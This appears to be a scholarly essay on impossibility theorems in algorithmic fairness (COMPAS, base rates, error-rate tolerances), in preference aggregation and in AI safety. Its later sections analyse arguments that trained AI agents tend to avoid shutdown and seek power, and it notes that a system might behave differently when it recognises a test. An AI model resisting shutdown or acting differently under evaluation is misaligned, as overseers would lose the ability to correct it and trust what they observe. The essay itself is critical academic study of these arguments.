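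The result also depends on whose harm the judge averages. Suppose the false positive rate in Broward County were 23 per cent for both races. Among 100 black defendants, about 49 would not reoffend, so about 11 would be false positives, compared with about 14 among 100 white defendants. The average harm would be the same for both races among people who would not reoffend, but not among all defendants. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this in a note and show that calibration isn't necessary when harm is averaged over all defendants either, although the error rates would then have to differ.

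Loi and Heitz conclude that an example in which fairness requires calibration doesn't show that fairness always requires it, and the same goes for equal error rates. If they are right, the fairness theorems create a moral dilemma only where fairness requires both for the same use of a tool. COMPAS may be such a case, because judges rely on what a score means and defendants are harmed by the mistakes. Loi and Heitz don't settle whether it is.

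Whether a score is calibrated also depends on which groups are checked. In another of their examples, 100 people have a score of 80 per cent and 80 of them reoffend, so the score is calibrated for the group as a whole. But 80 of the 81 men reoffend, and none of the 19 women do. A tool can likewise be calibrated for black and white defendants while being badly wrong about women of both races.

### Thorstad's three challenges

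Critics of the power-seeking theorems make a similar objection about the word "power". In those theorems, a state's power is roughly how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over many possible goals. Showing that AI systems threaten humanity requires connecting this average to people losing control of their future.

Thorstad argues that even if power would help an agent achieve most goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, still less that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He compares power to money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest of these claims, and he raises three challenges to deriving it from the theorems.

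He calls the first *premise shifting*. The theorems most directly support a claim about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system was trying to do so.

Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources at others' expense could fill the gap. Thorstad replies that their definition of power is too broad for this, since an agent can seek power in their sense to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. He allows that the argument would work if agents had to disempower humanity completely to avoid being shut down, but Turner and colleagues didn't prove this.

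His second challenge, *threat durability*, is that a simple change to the environment seems to remove the danger. In the earlier example, a robot can go left to an off switch or right to one of three rooms. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the robot can move around in but never leave. These states could stand for harmless internal processes such as counting sheep.

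If Dreamland has nine states and the robot can stay in any of them, there are 12 places where it could end up. When each place has a different reward, the best one is in Dreamland in nine out of every 12 ways of assigning the rewards. The robot therefore tends to go to Dreamland and stay there, for the same reason it tended to avoid the off switch.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems have two answers. They could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then the threat is easy to fix, because developers only need to offer agents a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, so having nine of them adds nothing. Thorstad finds this second answer more plausible. But if an agent might treat a whole network of states much like a single one, then a model's having only one off state is little evidence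 of whether real agents would avoid shutdown.

The first answer is less damaging than he suggests, because adding states to a model is much easier than giving a real system attractive alternatives to acting in the world. The second is the real problem for the theorems. Their count changes with the number of off states in the model, so defending it requires an independent reason for treating some outcomes as different and others as the same.

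The third challenge is that permutations, the rearrangements of rewards that the theorems count, are *motivationally inert*. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose it values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of those numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but this agent will still switch itself off. The theorems are informative about its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements.

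Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of the values would make him prefer a crime, but the longer list doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal. His upbringing and capacity for moral learning made some values far more likely than others, and he expects the same of a superintelligent agent that has learned from reasonably good training.

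This last challenge resembles Turner's own later criticism that a trained system's goals need not match its reward function. Neither criticism shows that training will produce good goals. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent could learn enough about morality to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity, but an agent can understand that people object to something without caring that they do. His challenge is a good reason not to treat the share of rearrangements as a forecast, but Thorstad's optimism about training needs separate evidence.

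### Gallow's random desires

Even if an agent's goals are random, much less may follow than is usually claimed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks which choices she is more likely than chance to make, such as whether she would pick one of four options with a probability above one in four.

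Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. He argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks of such a pursuit would be tiny for a superintelligence like Sia is already assuming something about her desires.

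The details of a task matter too. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for her to spend time improving herself or hoarding resources first. More generally, Gallow proves that for any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. He points out that this doesn't refute the claim about power, which concerns what is likely rather than what is possible.

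Gallow finds that Sia, a randomly motivated agent, tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her current desires, and options that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. In a particular decision, pursuing one of these may also give her more choices later, but it doesn't always. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce her options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

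One of the three biases is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the claim that certain means promote almost any goal also needs a definition of what it is to promote a goal.

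Gallow is also wary of the word "power". If it means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. But free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody expects a superintelligence to stockpile them. If power means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider and may make others resentful. He concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

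### Tarsney's defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts much of this criticism but thinks the original claim contains an important truth. He drops the rewards of the earlier theorems and considers an agent that makes a series of choices, some followed by chance events, until it reaches a final outcome. The agent can want any outcomes, as long as it isn't indifferent between all of them and it chooses the option whose outcomes it values most on average.

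For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of prospects, which are probabilities over outcomes. He makes this precise in four ways. The simplest is *inclusion*, by which one position is more powerful than another if it offers every prospect the other does and at least one more. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. The agent may prefer one of the extra prospects, and if it doesn't, it can still choose any prospect the other position offers.

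A stricter definition gives a stronger result. Suppose that in one position an agent faces three outcomes with a chance of one-third each and can't change those chances. In another position it can move up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Tarsney calls this *interiority*, because the prospects in the first position lie strictly inside the range available in the second. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes can do a little better in the second position, so it will choose that position and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

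This result avoids Thorstad's third challenge because it doesn't depend on how training selects an agent's goals. It also avoids the Dreamland problem because it compares prospects directly instead of counting states. But it applies to very few real choices, because most close off some prospects while opening others, so neither position contains everything the other offers.

The case of survival shows how much the result depends on the details. Tarsney argues that survival gives an agent at least as much power as death, because a living agent could usually get the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing, though he admits that this takes some idealization. The argument fails for the robot at the fork if the robot values being off in itself, because a robot standing idle is not off.

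Tarsney's other two definitions allow relabelling, so one position can count as more powerful than another if its range of prospects is wider after some outcomes are swapped. These definitions cover many more choices but support weaker conclusions. Under *permuted inclusion*, a random agent is only guaranteed to be at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. Under *permuted interiority*, it is more likely to choose the more powerful position but not certain to. Both results assume that every relabelling of an agent's goals is equally likely, so they are open to the same objection about training as the earlier theorems. A large enough Dreamland could also count as powerful by these definitions.

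Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. His example compares two positions and works for any number of outcomes. With four outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out one, leaving the other three with a one-third chance each. In the second position, it can raise the chance of one outcome to one-half, leaving the other three with one-sixth each.

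An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It prefers the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome and be certain of getting 1, to the second, where it can expect only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. It prefers the second position because it can expect 1/2 there and only 1/3 in the first. Neither position is simply more powerful, so predicting the choice requires some knowledge of what the agent wants, which is close to Gallow's point and Thorstad's.

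Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For almost any agent, such power would be at least nearly as good as any alternative, and it would be tempting unless the agent already had good prospects or seeking power had very large drawbacks. So the theory predicts more about a superhuman system that could dominate the world than about one that must contend with many rivals, as even the most powerful people do now.

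He explicitly doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, or that aligning them will be hard. An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power, in which case even the interiority result wouldn't guarantee that it chooses the more powerful position. Outside that result, he doesn't calculate how much more likely an agent is to choose power. He thinks the exact figure matters less than it might seem, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. That fairly answers anyone who demands near certainty before worrying, but his theorems don't establish that the chance is that high.

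He also doesn't show that one agent's gain in power is another's loss. In his example, friends ordering a pizza all like the same toppings, but would give way if anyone suggested something else. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza by his definition, and nobody has lost any. He suspects that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the proof to later work.

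### Where the comparison breaks down

In the pizza example, the friends all have absolute power in the formal sense, but nobody dominates anybody. Hedden's coin example makes roughly the same point about "fair", since nobody suffers an injustice even though the two rooms have unequal error rates. A reader who relied on the ordinary meaning of either word would wrongly expect a problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues call their three requirements fairness conditions, but they don't define a quantity called fairness, and their proof compares average scores. Turner and colleagues, however, do define a quantity called power, and one of their main theorems is about which actions tend to lead to more of it. This theorem is therefore easier to mistake for a result about power in the ordinary sense.

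A single counterexample also proves more against a fairness standard than against the claim about power-seeking. Hedden needs only one fair case that violates a standard to show that the standard isn't necessary for fairness. The claim about power-seeking is a prediction about what many agents would do, so one harmless agent, such as one that only wants to deliver milk, doesn't refute it. To weaken the prediction, critics have to show that the reasons for expecting power-seeking are bad or that harmless agents are common. Thorstad and Gallow mostly do the first.

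More data would help with the dispute about power-seeking, but not the one about fairness. From a perfect record of every arrest in Broward County, we could learn exactly how the error rates differ, but not whether a fair court must equalize them. That question requires a moral argument, so Hedden and his critics could agree on every number and still disagree about it. Whether AI systems pursue power can be at least partly investigated by training systems and observing them, and Gallow calls for more careful empirical work.

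Rejecting the formal term has different consequences in the two cases. If Hedden is right, a tool used by a court can have unequal error rates without being unfair, although the court may have other reasons to change how it uses the scores. If Thorstad is right, one argument for expecting a catastrophe fails, but AI systems could still be dangerous for reasons the theorems don't cover. He claims only that the leading arguments don't establish the danger, not that the systems are safe.

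## What survives when the assumptions are relaxed

The fairness theorems give their strongest results for exact equality between groups, which nobody in the COMPAS dispute was asking for. A court wouldn't scrap a tool because its false positive rate was 30 per cent for one race and 31 per cent for the other. Bell and colleagues therefore asked how much of the conflict remains when the rates only have to be close.

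### Counting with a tolerance

They start from Chouldechova's identity, which ties a group's FPR to its base rate, PPV and FNR. They let FPR, PPV and FNR each differ between groups by up to a chosen number of percentage points, instead of requiring them to match, and count the combinations of rates that satisfy the identity in both groups. To keep the count finite, they use whole percentages and 11 possible base rates for each group. They also leave out PPVs and FNRs of 100 per cent.

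With no tolerance there are 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates, as the theorem requires. With a tolerance of ten points there are 199,314. Here are the totals, with the counts for a few pairs of base rates:

| Base rates of the two groups | No tolerance | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 574 | 1,538 | 4,696 | 13,500 |
| 40% and 50% | 0 | 106 | 1,116 | 8,264 |
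| 30% and 50% | 0 | 12 | 257 | 2,269 |
| 10% and 20% | 0 | 12 | 250 | 3,666 |
| All 121 pairings | 3,640 | 9,964 | 36,796 | 199,314 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that with a five-point tolerance, there are many feasible combinations as long as the base rates differ by less than 20 points. They consider this good news because gaps of 10 to 15 points are common and a five-point tolerance is reasonable in many settings.

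The base rates still matter a great deal. With a tolerance of five points, moving from equal base rates of 50 per cent to base rates of 40 and 50 per cent removes three-quarters of the combinations, and a 20-point gap removes about 95 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the 36,796 combinations have equal base rates. The levels of the base rates matter as well as the gap between them. Base rates of 10 and 20 per cent leave far fewer combinations than 40 and 50 per cent, because the identity depends on the odds, which differ by a factor of 2.25 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

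These counts also include every combination that is arithmetically possible, whether or not a useful model would produce it. When both base rates are 50 per cent, 531 of the 4,696 combinations have PPVs below 25 per cent, which is worse than flagging people at random.

### Broward County within five points

Base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, as in ProPublica's counts, are close enough for a five-point tolerance. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 65 per cent for black defendants and 60 per cent for white defendants, with FNRs of 60 and 55 per cent. The identity gives the FPRs:

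Black defendants: 0.51/0.49 × 0.35/0.65 × 0.40 = 0.22

White defendants: 0.39/0.61 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.45 = 0.19

Each of the three rates now differs by at most five points between the two groups, so the tool roughly meets both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria. But it misses most of the reoffenders in both groups.

It doesn't take a better predictor than COMPAS to get this close. Suppose the county kept the published ratings but cancelled 45 per cent of the higher-risk ratings of black defendants and 15 per cent of those of white defendants, choosing at random. On average, the rates would be as follows:

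| | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS as published, black defendants | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| COMPAS as published, white defendants | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| After random cancellation, black defendants | 25% | 60% | 63% |
| After random cancellation, white defendants | 20% | 56% | 59% |

Again, every gap is within five points. The number of people wrongly flagged falls from 1,154 to about 740, while the number of reoffenders rated low-risk, out of 2,867, rises from 993 to about 1,685. I doubt anyone would defend this policy, but it shows how easily a tool can meet a tolerance. Cancelling flags at random doesn't change the PPVs, but it shrinks the share of people flagged in every category, so the differences between those shares shrink too. For the same reason, a tool that flagged almost nobody would have nearly equal error rates.

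A better tool could miss fewer reoffenders. With PPVs of 65 and 60 per cent, its FNRs could fall to about 47 and 42 per cent before the gap in FPRs passed five points. It would have to identify more white reoffenders than the published ratings did, with a slightly higher PPV.

Bell and colleagues also analyse a version that replaces PPV with overall accuracy, the share of all ratings that are right. If two groups have the same FPR and FNR, their accuracy differs by the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the FPR and the FNR. Allowing each of the three measures to differ by a tolerance γ gives 2γ of slack in total. With a base-rate gap of *d*, the conditions can therefore hold whenever the FPR and FNR are within 2γ/*d* of each other. When *d* is more than 2γ, the share of all possible pairs of FPR and FNR that qualify is

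4γ/*d* − 4γ²/*d*².

For a 12-point gap and a five-point tolerance, that is 97 per cent. But equal accuracy and equal error rates were never strictly incompatible. A tool with an FPR and an FNR of 30 per cent in both groups is right about 70 per cent of each group, whatever the base rates. The paper presents this combination as a variation on the impossibility theorem, which makes the original conflict seem easier to escape than it is. Northpointe's standard was equal PPV, and the tolerance helps much less there.

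### The tests on five datasets

The published version of the paper tests the idea on five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes patients in Bangladesh and American census data. They provide 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people, such as passing a maths exam and sex. For each combination, an optimiser searches for a way to select a given share of the people so that the FPR, FNR and PPV are all close across groups, without lowering the overall PPV. At least 30 per cent of those selected must be selected wrongly, which rules out perfect prediction.

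The optimiser succeeded for at least some selection sizes in 29 of the 32 cases, and for every size in 15 of them. The three failures were the Ukrainian-language exam by sex (a base-rate gap of 6.4 points), the Taiwanese loans by education level (14.85 points), and the German exam by urban or rural home (18.4 points, with base rates of 27 per cent for rural students and 9 per cent for urban students). When the optimiser had to make mistakes in only 15 per cent of its selections, it found acceptable selections for German, but only if it chose between 5 and 10 per cent of the students.

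The optimiser failed on the Ukrainian-language results, where the base rates differed by 6.4 points, but not on the census data on travel times, where they differed by 20.6 points. As in the counts, a given gap is harder to handle when base rates are low. The Ukrainian-language base rates were 4.3 and 10.7 per cent, so one was two and a half times the other.

The tests require the ratio between groups to be between 0.8 and 1.2 for each measure, rather than using the five-point tolerance, because Bell and colleagues recognised that a tolerance in points is too loose when the rates are small. FPRs of 0.2 and 4 per cent are within five points, although one is 20 times the other. The change is sensible, but it means the 29 successes don't directly confirm the counts for the five-point tolerance.

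A bigger limitation is that the optimiser is given everyone's true outcome. It can therefore spread mistaken selections across the groups so that the rates come out close. A real tool can't place its mistakes this way because it has only inputs such as age, past arrests or exam history. Bell and colleagues point out that a model exists for any selection the optimiser finds, since a function could list the selected people, but such a function would be useless for the next defendant. They leave open how to find a model that works, and whether having many feasible ones makes the search easier.

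### Models tested on later data

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, trained models and tested them on cases whose outcomes the models had not seen. They studied four programmes with limited capacity. One chose 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, who were at risk of returning to jail, for mental-health outreach. The others concerned housing inspections in San Jose, students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, and school projects that might not attract enough donations.

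The researchers' standard was equal *recall*. Recall is the share of people in need whom the programme reaches, or 1 − FNR. Without adjustment, recall in the Kansas data was about 50 per cent higher for white people than for others, and some gaps in the other programmes were larger. The researchers then used one period's data to set a different cutoff for each group, and applied those cutoffs to a later period. Recall became much more equal, and the PPV among the people selected changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

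They suggest that the trade-off was small because, when a programme can help only a few people, those just above and just below the cutoff all have fairly high risks, so replacing some with others loses little. They expect larger trade-offs where a programme selects more people. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS rated about half of the black and white defendants combined as higher-risk, so a court shouldn't assume that its trade-off would also be small.

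The study by Rodolfa and colleagues also tests the conflict between a single standard of fairness and overall accuracy, whereas Chouldechova's theorem concerns a conflict between standards of fairness. They did not require PPVs or FPRs to match between groups. Their results weaken the common belief that fairness must greatly reduce accuracy, but do not affect the theorem.

Their choice of measure does expose a weakness in the tests by Bell and colleagues. Suppose a programme reaches 10 per cent of the people in need in one group and 2 per cent in another. The FNRs are 90 and 98 per cent, a ratio of 1.09, which would pass. But measured by recall, people in need in the first group are five times as likely to get help. Bell and colleagues found that the conditions are easier to meet when few people are selected, and part of the reason may be that the ratio of FNRs stays close to 1 when a programme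 misses nearly everyone in need.

### Putting the conditions on different outputs

Another approach keeps the equalities exact but requires calibration only of the score, and equal error rates only of the decisions made by applying a cutoff to it. Both can hold at once, as they did for the invented groups A and B. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when this is possible and how to do it with the least loss of accuracy.

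The main step is a test of whether a set of ratings can come from a calibrated score with a common cutoff. They can if and only if, in each group, the share of positives is at least as high as the cutoff among people rated high-risk and below the cutoff among people rated low-risk. The condition is necessary because everyone rated high-risk has a score at or above the cutoff, so their average score, which calibration makes equal to their share of positives, must be too. The same reasoning applies below the cutoff. The condition is sufficient because the tool can use those shares as its scores.

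Here is the test applied to Broward County, supposing that a tool gave black defendants the error rates that COMPAS had for white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 48% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk people with a new arrest | 70% | 59% |
| Share of low-risk people with a new arrest | 40% | 29% |

A tool could give people scores of 70, 59, 40 or 29 per cent, which would be calibrated within each race. Any cutoff between 40 and 59 per cent would separate the high-risk groups from the low-risk groups, and a cutoff of 50 per cent would produce equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar got a finer version of this result by reworking the COMPAS scores. Their method sometimes uses chance, so two people with the same original score may get different new scores.

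This would satisfy both ProPublica's demand for equal error rates and Corbett-Davies and colleagues' demand that a score mean the same for every race. Northpointe could still complain, because the positive predictive values would differ by race. The average scores of positives and negatives would also remain unequal across races, so the result is consistent with both fairness theorems.

Better information makes calibration and equal error rates easier to combine. Reich and Vijaykumar simulated a lender that wanted creditworthy applicants to have the same chance of a loan regardless of education. With all the available data and no adjustment, the chances were 79.5 per cent for the more educated and 66.1 per cent for the less educated. Their method made both 72.7 per cent, at a small cost to the lender. Leaving out the sensitive data, a common precaution, lowered the chances to 60.3 and 51.8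 per cent and cost the lender more.

### Whether the conflict is useful

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, go further and argue that researchers should value conflicting fairness measures. Their strongest argument is that each measure represents what some people mean by fairness. If an audit leaves out the false positive rate to make its remaining standards consistent, people who were wrongly flagged still have a complaint, but the audit no longer records it. They also compare fairness to intelligence, which no single test captures.

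They also argue that training a model on several conflicting objectives stops it from exploiting the quirks of any one of them. Most of the evidence comes from other fields. In one medical-imaging study they cite, a privacy constraint made a model slightly worse on its own hospital's data and better on data from other hospitals. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a risk score with conflicting fairness targets would predict crime better.

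Dai and Xiao recommend setting an acceptable range for each measure, and they rely on Bell and colleagues for evidence that models can meet several ranges at once. (They say the evidence covers 18 real-world datasets, but the published paper has five.) They concede that the right ranges depend on the setting, the law and the people affected. Much of the original dispute therefore remains. Agreeing on how far each standard may give way is easier than choosing between standards, but it is still a moral question. ProPublica and Northpointe could agree to report every measure and then argue about whether a five-point gap in FPRs is as acceptable as a five-point gap in PPVs.

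### Ways round Arrow's theorem

The aggregation theorems can also lose much of their force. Arrow's theorem covers rules that receive only rankings, so one way out is to ask how strongly people prefer each option. Suppose the three raters from the earlier cycle score the responses from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
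| Total | 15 | 16 | 13 |

Adding up the scores ranks B first, A second and C third. The result is always consistent, nobody is a dictator, and the order of A and B depends only on the scores for A and B. Two of the raters prefer A to B, but rater 2's preference for B is strong enough to outweigh theirs.

This works only if a point means the same to every rater. One person's 10 may be another's 7, and a rater who exaggerates gains influence. If raters rescale their scores so that their favourite always gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0, adding or removing an option can change the other options' scores, so the result can again depend on irrelevant options. When developers only ask which of two responses is better, a single answer doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers it.

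Another solution is to restrict the preferences. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting avoids cycles when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be put in a line, such as from most to least cautious, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. The three raters' preferences aren't single-peaked in any arrangement of the responses, because every response is some rater's last choice, and single-peaked preferences would never put the middle response last. Raters may well have single-peaked preferences if they disagree only about how cautious a chatbot should be, but may not if they also disagree about politics, tone and accuracy.

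Developers can also drop one of Arrow's conditions. The Borda count drops independence. Another rule drops full transitivity but meets every other condition. It ranks one response above another only when at least one rater prefers it and no rater prefers the other, and it treats all other pairs as ties. A can then tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. But this rule gives each rater a veto, and for the three raters in the cycle, all the responses would tie.

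As with the fairness theorems, developers have to choose which loss to accept. Summing scores requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which some economists reject, while the Borda count lets an unpopular option affect which option wins. Neither problem shows that developers can't combine preferences sensibly.

### Accepting a small failure rate

Zero-error limits change most when people accept some failures. The barrier to checking in *The Alignment Trap* applies to perfect safety, but testing whether a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time takes only about 300 random inputs, however many inputs are possible. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent tests would be at most 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or just under 5 per cent.

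For a failure rate of one in a million, the same method needs about three million tests without a failure. That may be practical when a computer can judge the results, but probably not when people have to. The tests must also resemble how people will use the system. Someone looking for a way to cause harm doesn't choose inputs at random, and a system that could recognise a test might behave differently during it.

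The limit on filters also weakens. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* fixes the number of responses first, but a developer can start with an acceptable failure rate and then choose the number of responses. If each response to a prompt has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, a filter with perfect judgement needs seven independent responses to get the risk of failure below one in a million. If the chance is 90 per cent, it needs 132. The proposition is still true, but the developer can meet the target for any fixed chance below 100 per cent.

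How much this relaxation helps depends on the harm. A system that answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail a thousand times daily. That might be tolerable for rude replies but unacceptable for instructions that could help someone kill many people. In Broward County, a slightly larger tolerance meant a slightly larger disparity, but if a single AI failure could be catastrophic, the acceptable rate may be so close to zero that the original limits are still a fair guide to how hard the problem is.

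### Power-seeking without optimal agents

The power-seeking theorems have a different logical form, so relaxing them has the opposite effect. An impossibility theorem rules out everything that meets a list of conditions, and easier conditions let more things through. The power-seeking theorems describe all the agents that meet certain assumptions, and weaker assumptions bring in more agents. (Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem is an exception on the fairness side, since it extended their conclusion to scores that only nearly meet the conditions.)

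Turner and Tadepalli replaced the assumption that the agent is optimal with *retargetability*. They considered procedures that use a setting, such as a reward function, to choose between two sets of outcomes. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set to the other if every setting that favours the first can be rearranged into a setting that favours the second and that the model allows.

The robot at the fork can end up in the off state or in one of three rooms. If the off state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with any room's gives a setting in which the robot goes to that room instead. The three possible swaps never produce the same setting twice, so at least three times as many settings favour a room as favour the off state. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, in general, *n* distinct ways of retargeting give a ratio of at least *n* to one. This settles whether having more options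 makes the tendency stronger, which the 2021 paper had left open.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choice. It covers an agent that always picks the best outcome and a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and chooses the one that looks best. It excludes an agent that does the same thing in every setting.

The broader theorem also covers an agent that picks an end state by lottery. If the robot chose this way, it would end up in a room three times out of four under every reward function, and would count as tending to seek power. But it wouldn't work around an obstacle to reach a room or resist someone who tried to switch it off. The theorem therefore includes agents that give no reason for concern, so showing that a system is retargetable doesn't show that it pursues power persistently.

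Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects items from dangerous rooms. Suppose a reward for the key keeps an agent in the first room. Swapping that reward with the reward for a sword in another room should make the agent leave, provided that the training method explores well enough to find the sword. Agents trained with DQN, an early method for game-playing agents, never left the first room, so changing these rewards made no difference. Go-Explore, a later method, explores much better and is probably retargetable.

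"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" infers that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones would produce agents that seek power in the real world. The first claim is plausible, since a useful method should be able to train a system for many different tasks. The second, much of which the paper labels speculation, requires that different rewards give an agent different internal goals and that the agent pursues those goals competently outside training.

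The paper also lists cases where its results would not apply or would not be worrying, including systems that share human interests and systems that can be retargeted only between immediate actions, not final outcomes. It leaves open how to apply its main result to environments that have infinitely many states and are only partly observable. The new theorem still has the counting problem, because it gives every rearrangement the same weight.

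### Trained agents

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár try to reduce that last problem by taking training into account. They define the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, then consider a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid doing so. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

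The robot example roughly illustrates why. Suppose the robot was trained in another building and has never encountered the fork, the off switch or the three rooms. Its training rewards determine how much it values places in the old building, but not how much it values the three rooms or the off state. All 24 ways of assigning the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four end states fit the training equally well. If each is equally likely, the robot again prefers one of the rooms to the off state three times out of four.

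This improves on counting every reward function, because it excludes goals that conflict with the training. But the result still assumes that the agent has a goal, and that training leaves the choice among the remaining goals more or less to chance. Training may strongly favour some of those goals, for instance by leading an agent to treat a new off switch like one it has seen before. If developers had rewarded the robot for switching itself off on request in the old building, the strict definition would still allow all 24 arrangements at the new fork, but few people would expect the robot to be equally likely to learn each of them.

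## Base rates and assumptions about which goals AI systems have

How likely a trained robot is to avoid its off switch depends on how likely training is to produce each possible goal, and the power-seeking theorems don't supply those probabilities. The fairness theorems also need a number from outside the mathematics, the base rate, but researchers can at least estimate it from public records, even though those records have serious faults.

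In the COMPAS dispute, base rates determine whether the fairness theorems apply, because in Chouldechova's identity equal PPVs force unequal error rates only when the base rates differ. People also disagree about the base rates themselves. Broward County recorded new arrests, but a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a new crime, and nobody has a full record of new crimes.

### Arrests and crimes

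Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (Yale Law Journal, 2019) compares prediction to a mirror. A tool finds the traits that went with an event in past data, and its predictions rely on that pattern continuing. If the event happened more often to black people than to white people, an accurate tool will predict it more often for black people. Changing the tool can replace one disparity with another but can't remove them all. Judges also base their impressions on the past, and those impressions are much harder to inspect.

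Mayson goes too far in adding that, because COMPAS's forecasts were right equally often for both races, any disparity in its predictions reflects disparity in the data. Two groups can have the same base rate and the same positive predictive value while a tool flags 70 per cent of reoffenders in one group and 50 per cent in the other. In Broward County, the base rates accounted for much of the gap in false positive rates, but not all of it.

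Chouldechova's more important argument is about what the data measure. Most risk tools are supposed to predict crime, but they actually predict arrest, usually for any offence. Victims don't report most crimes, and police often can't identify the offender when they do. In 2017, American police made arrests for only 45.6 per cent of the violent offences and 17.6 per cent of the property offences in national figures. Chouldechova cites similar figures for 2015 and points out that some defendants with no new arrest may have reoffended without being caught. She warns that tests of a tool's fairness may be misleading if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

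(These percentages are for offences, so they don't tell us what share of reoffenders police catch. Someone who commits five property crimes, each with an independent 17.6 per cent chance of leading to arrest, has a 62 per cent chance of at least one arrest.)

Mayson calculates that in 2017 the national arrest rate for black people was at least twice the rate for white people in every category except drink-driving, drunkenness and liquor law violations. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high. Police may arrest black people more often for the same conduct, as appears to be the case with marijuana, which black and white Americans use at about the same rate. The groups may also commit some crimes at different rates, because crime has social and economic causes that affect them unequally. Such differences can go in either direction. White men, for example, have committed most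 American mass shootings in recent decades.

### If the recorded rates are wrong

Suppose, purely for illustration, that police arrest 85 per cent of black reoffenders and 65 per cent of white reoffenders. Suppose also that within each race they are equally likely to catch a reoffender whatever the COMPAS rating, and that they never arrest anyone who has done nothing. ProPublica's counts then give the following rates:

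| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, new arrests | 51% | 39% |
| Base rate, new crimes | 61% | 61% |
| PPV, new arrests | 63% | 59% |
| PPV, new crimes | 74% | 91% |
| FPR, new arrests | 45% | 23% |
| FPR, new crimes | 39% | 8% |

The tool gave 2,174 black defendants a higher-risk rating, and police rearrested 1,369 of them. If those 1,369 are 85 per cent of the group's reoffenders, about 1,611 of the 2,174 reoffended, or 74 per cent. The same calculation for white defendants gives 777 of 854, or 91 per cent. The false negative rates stay at 28 per cent for black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants.

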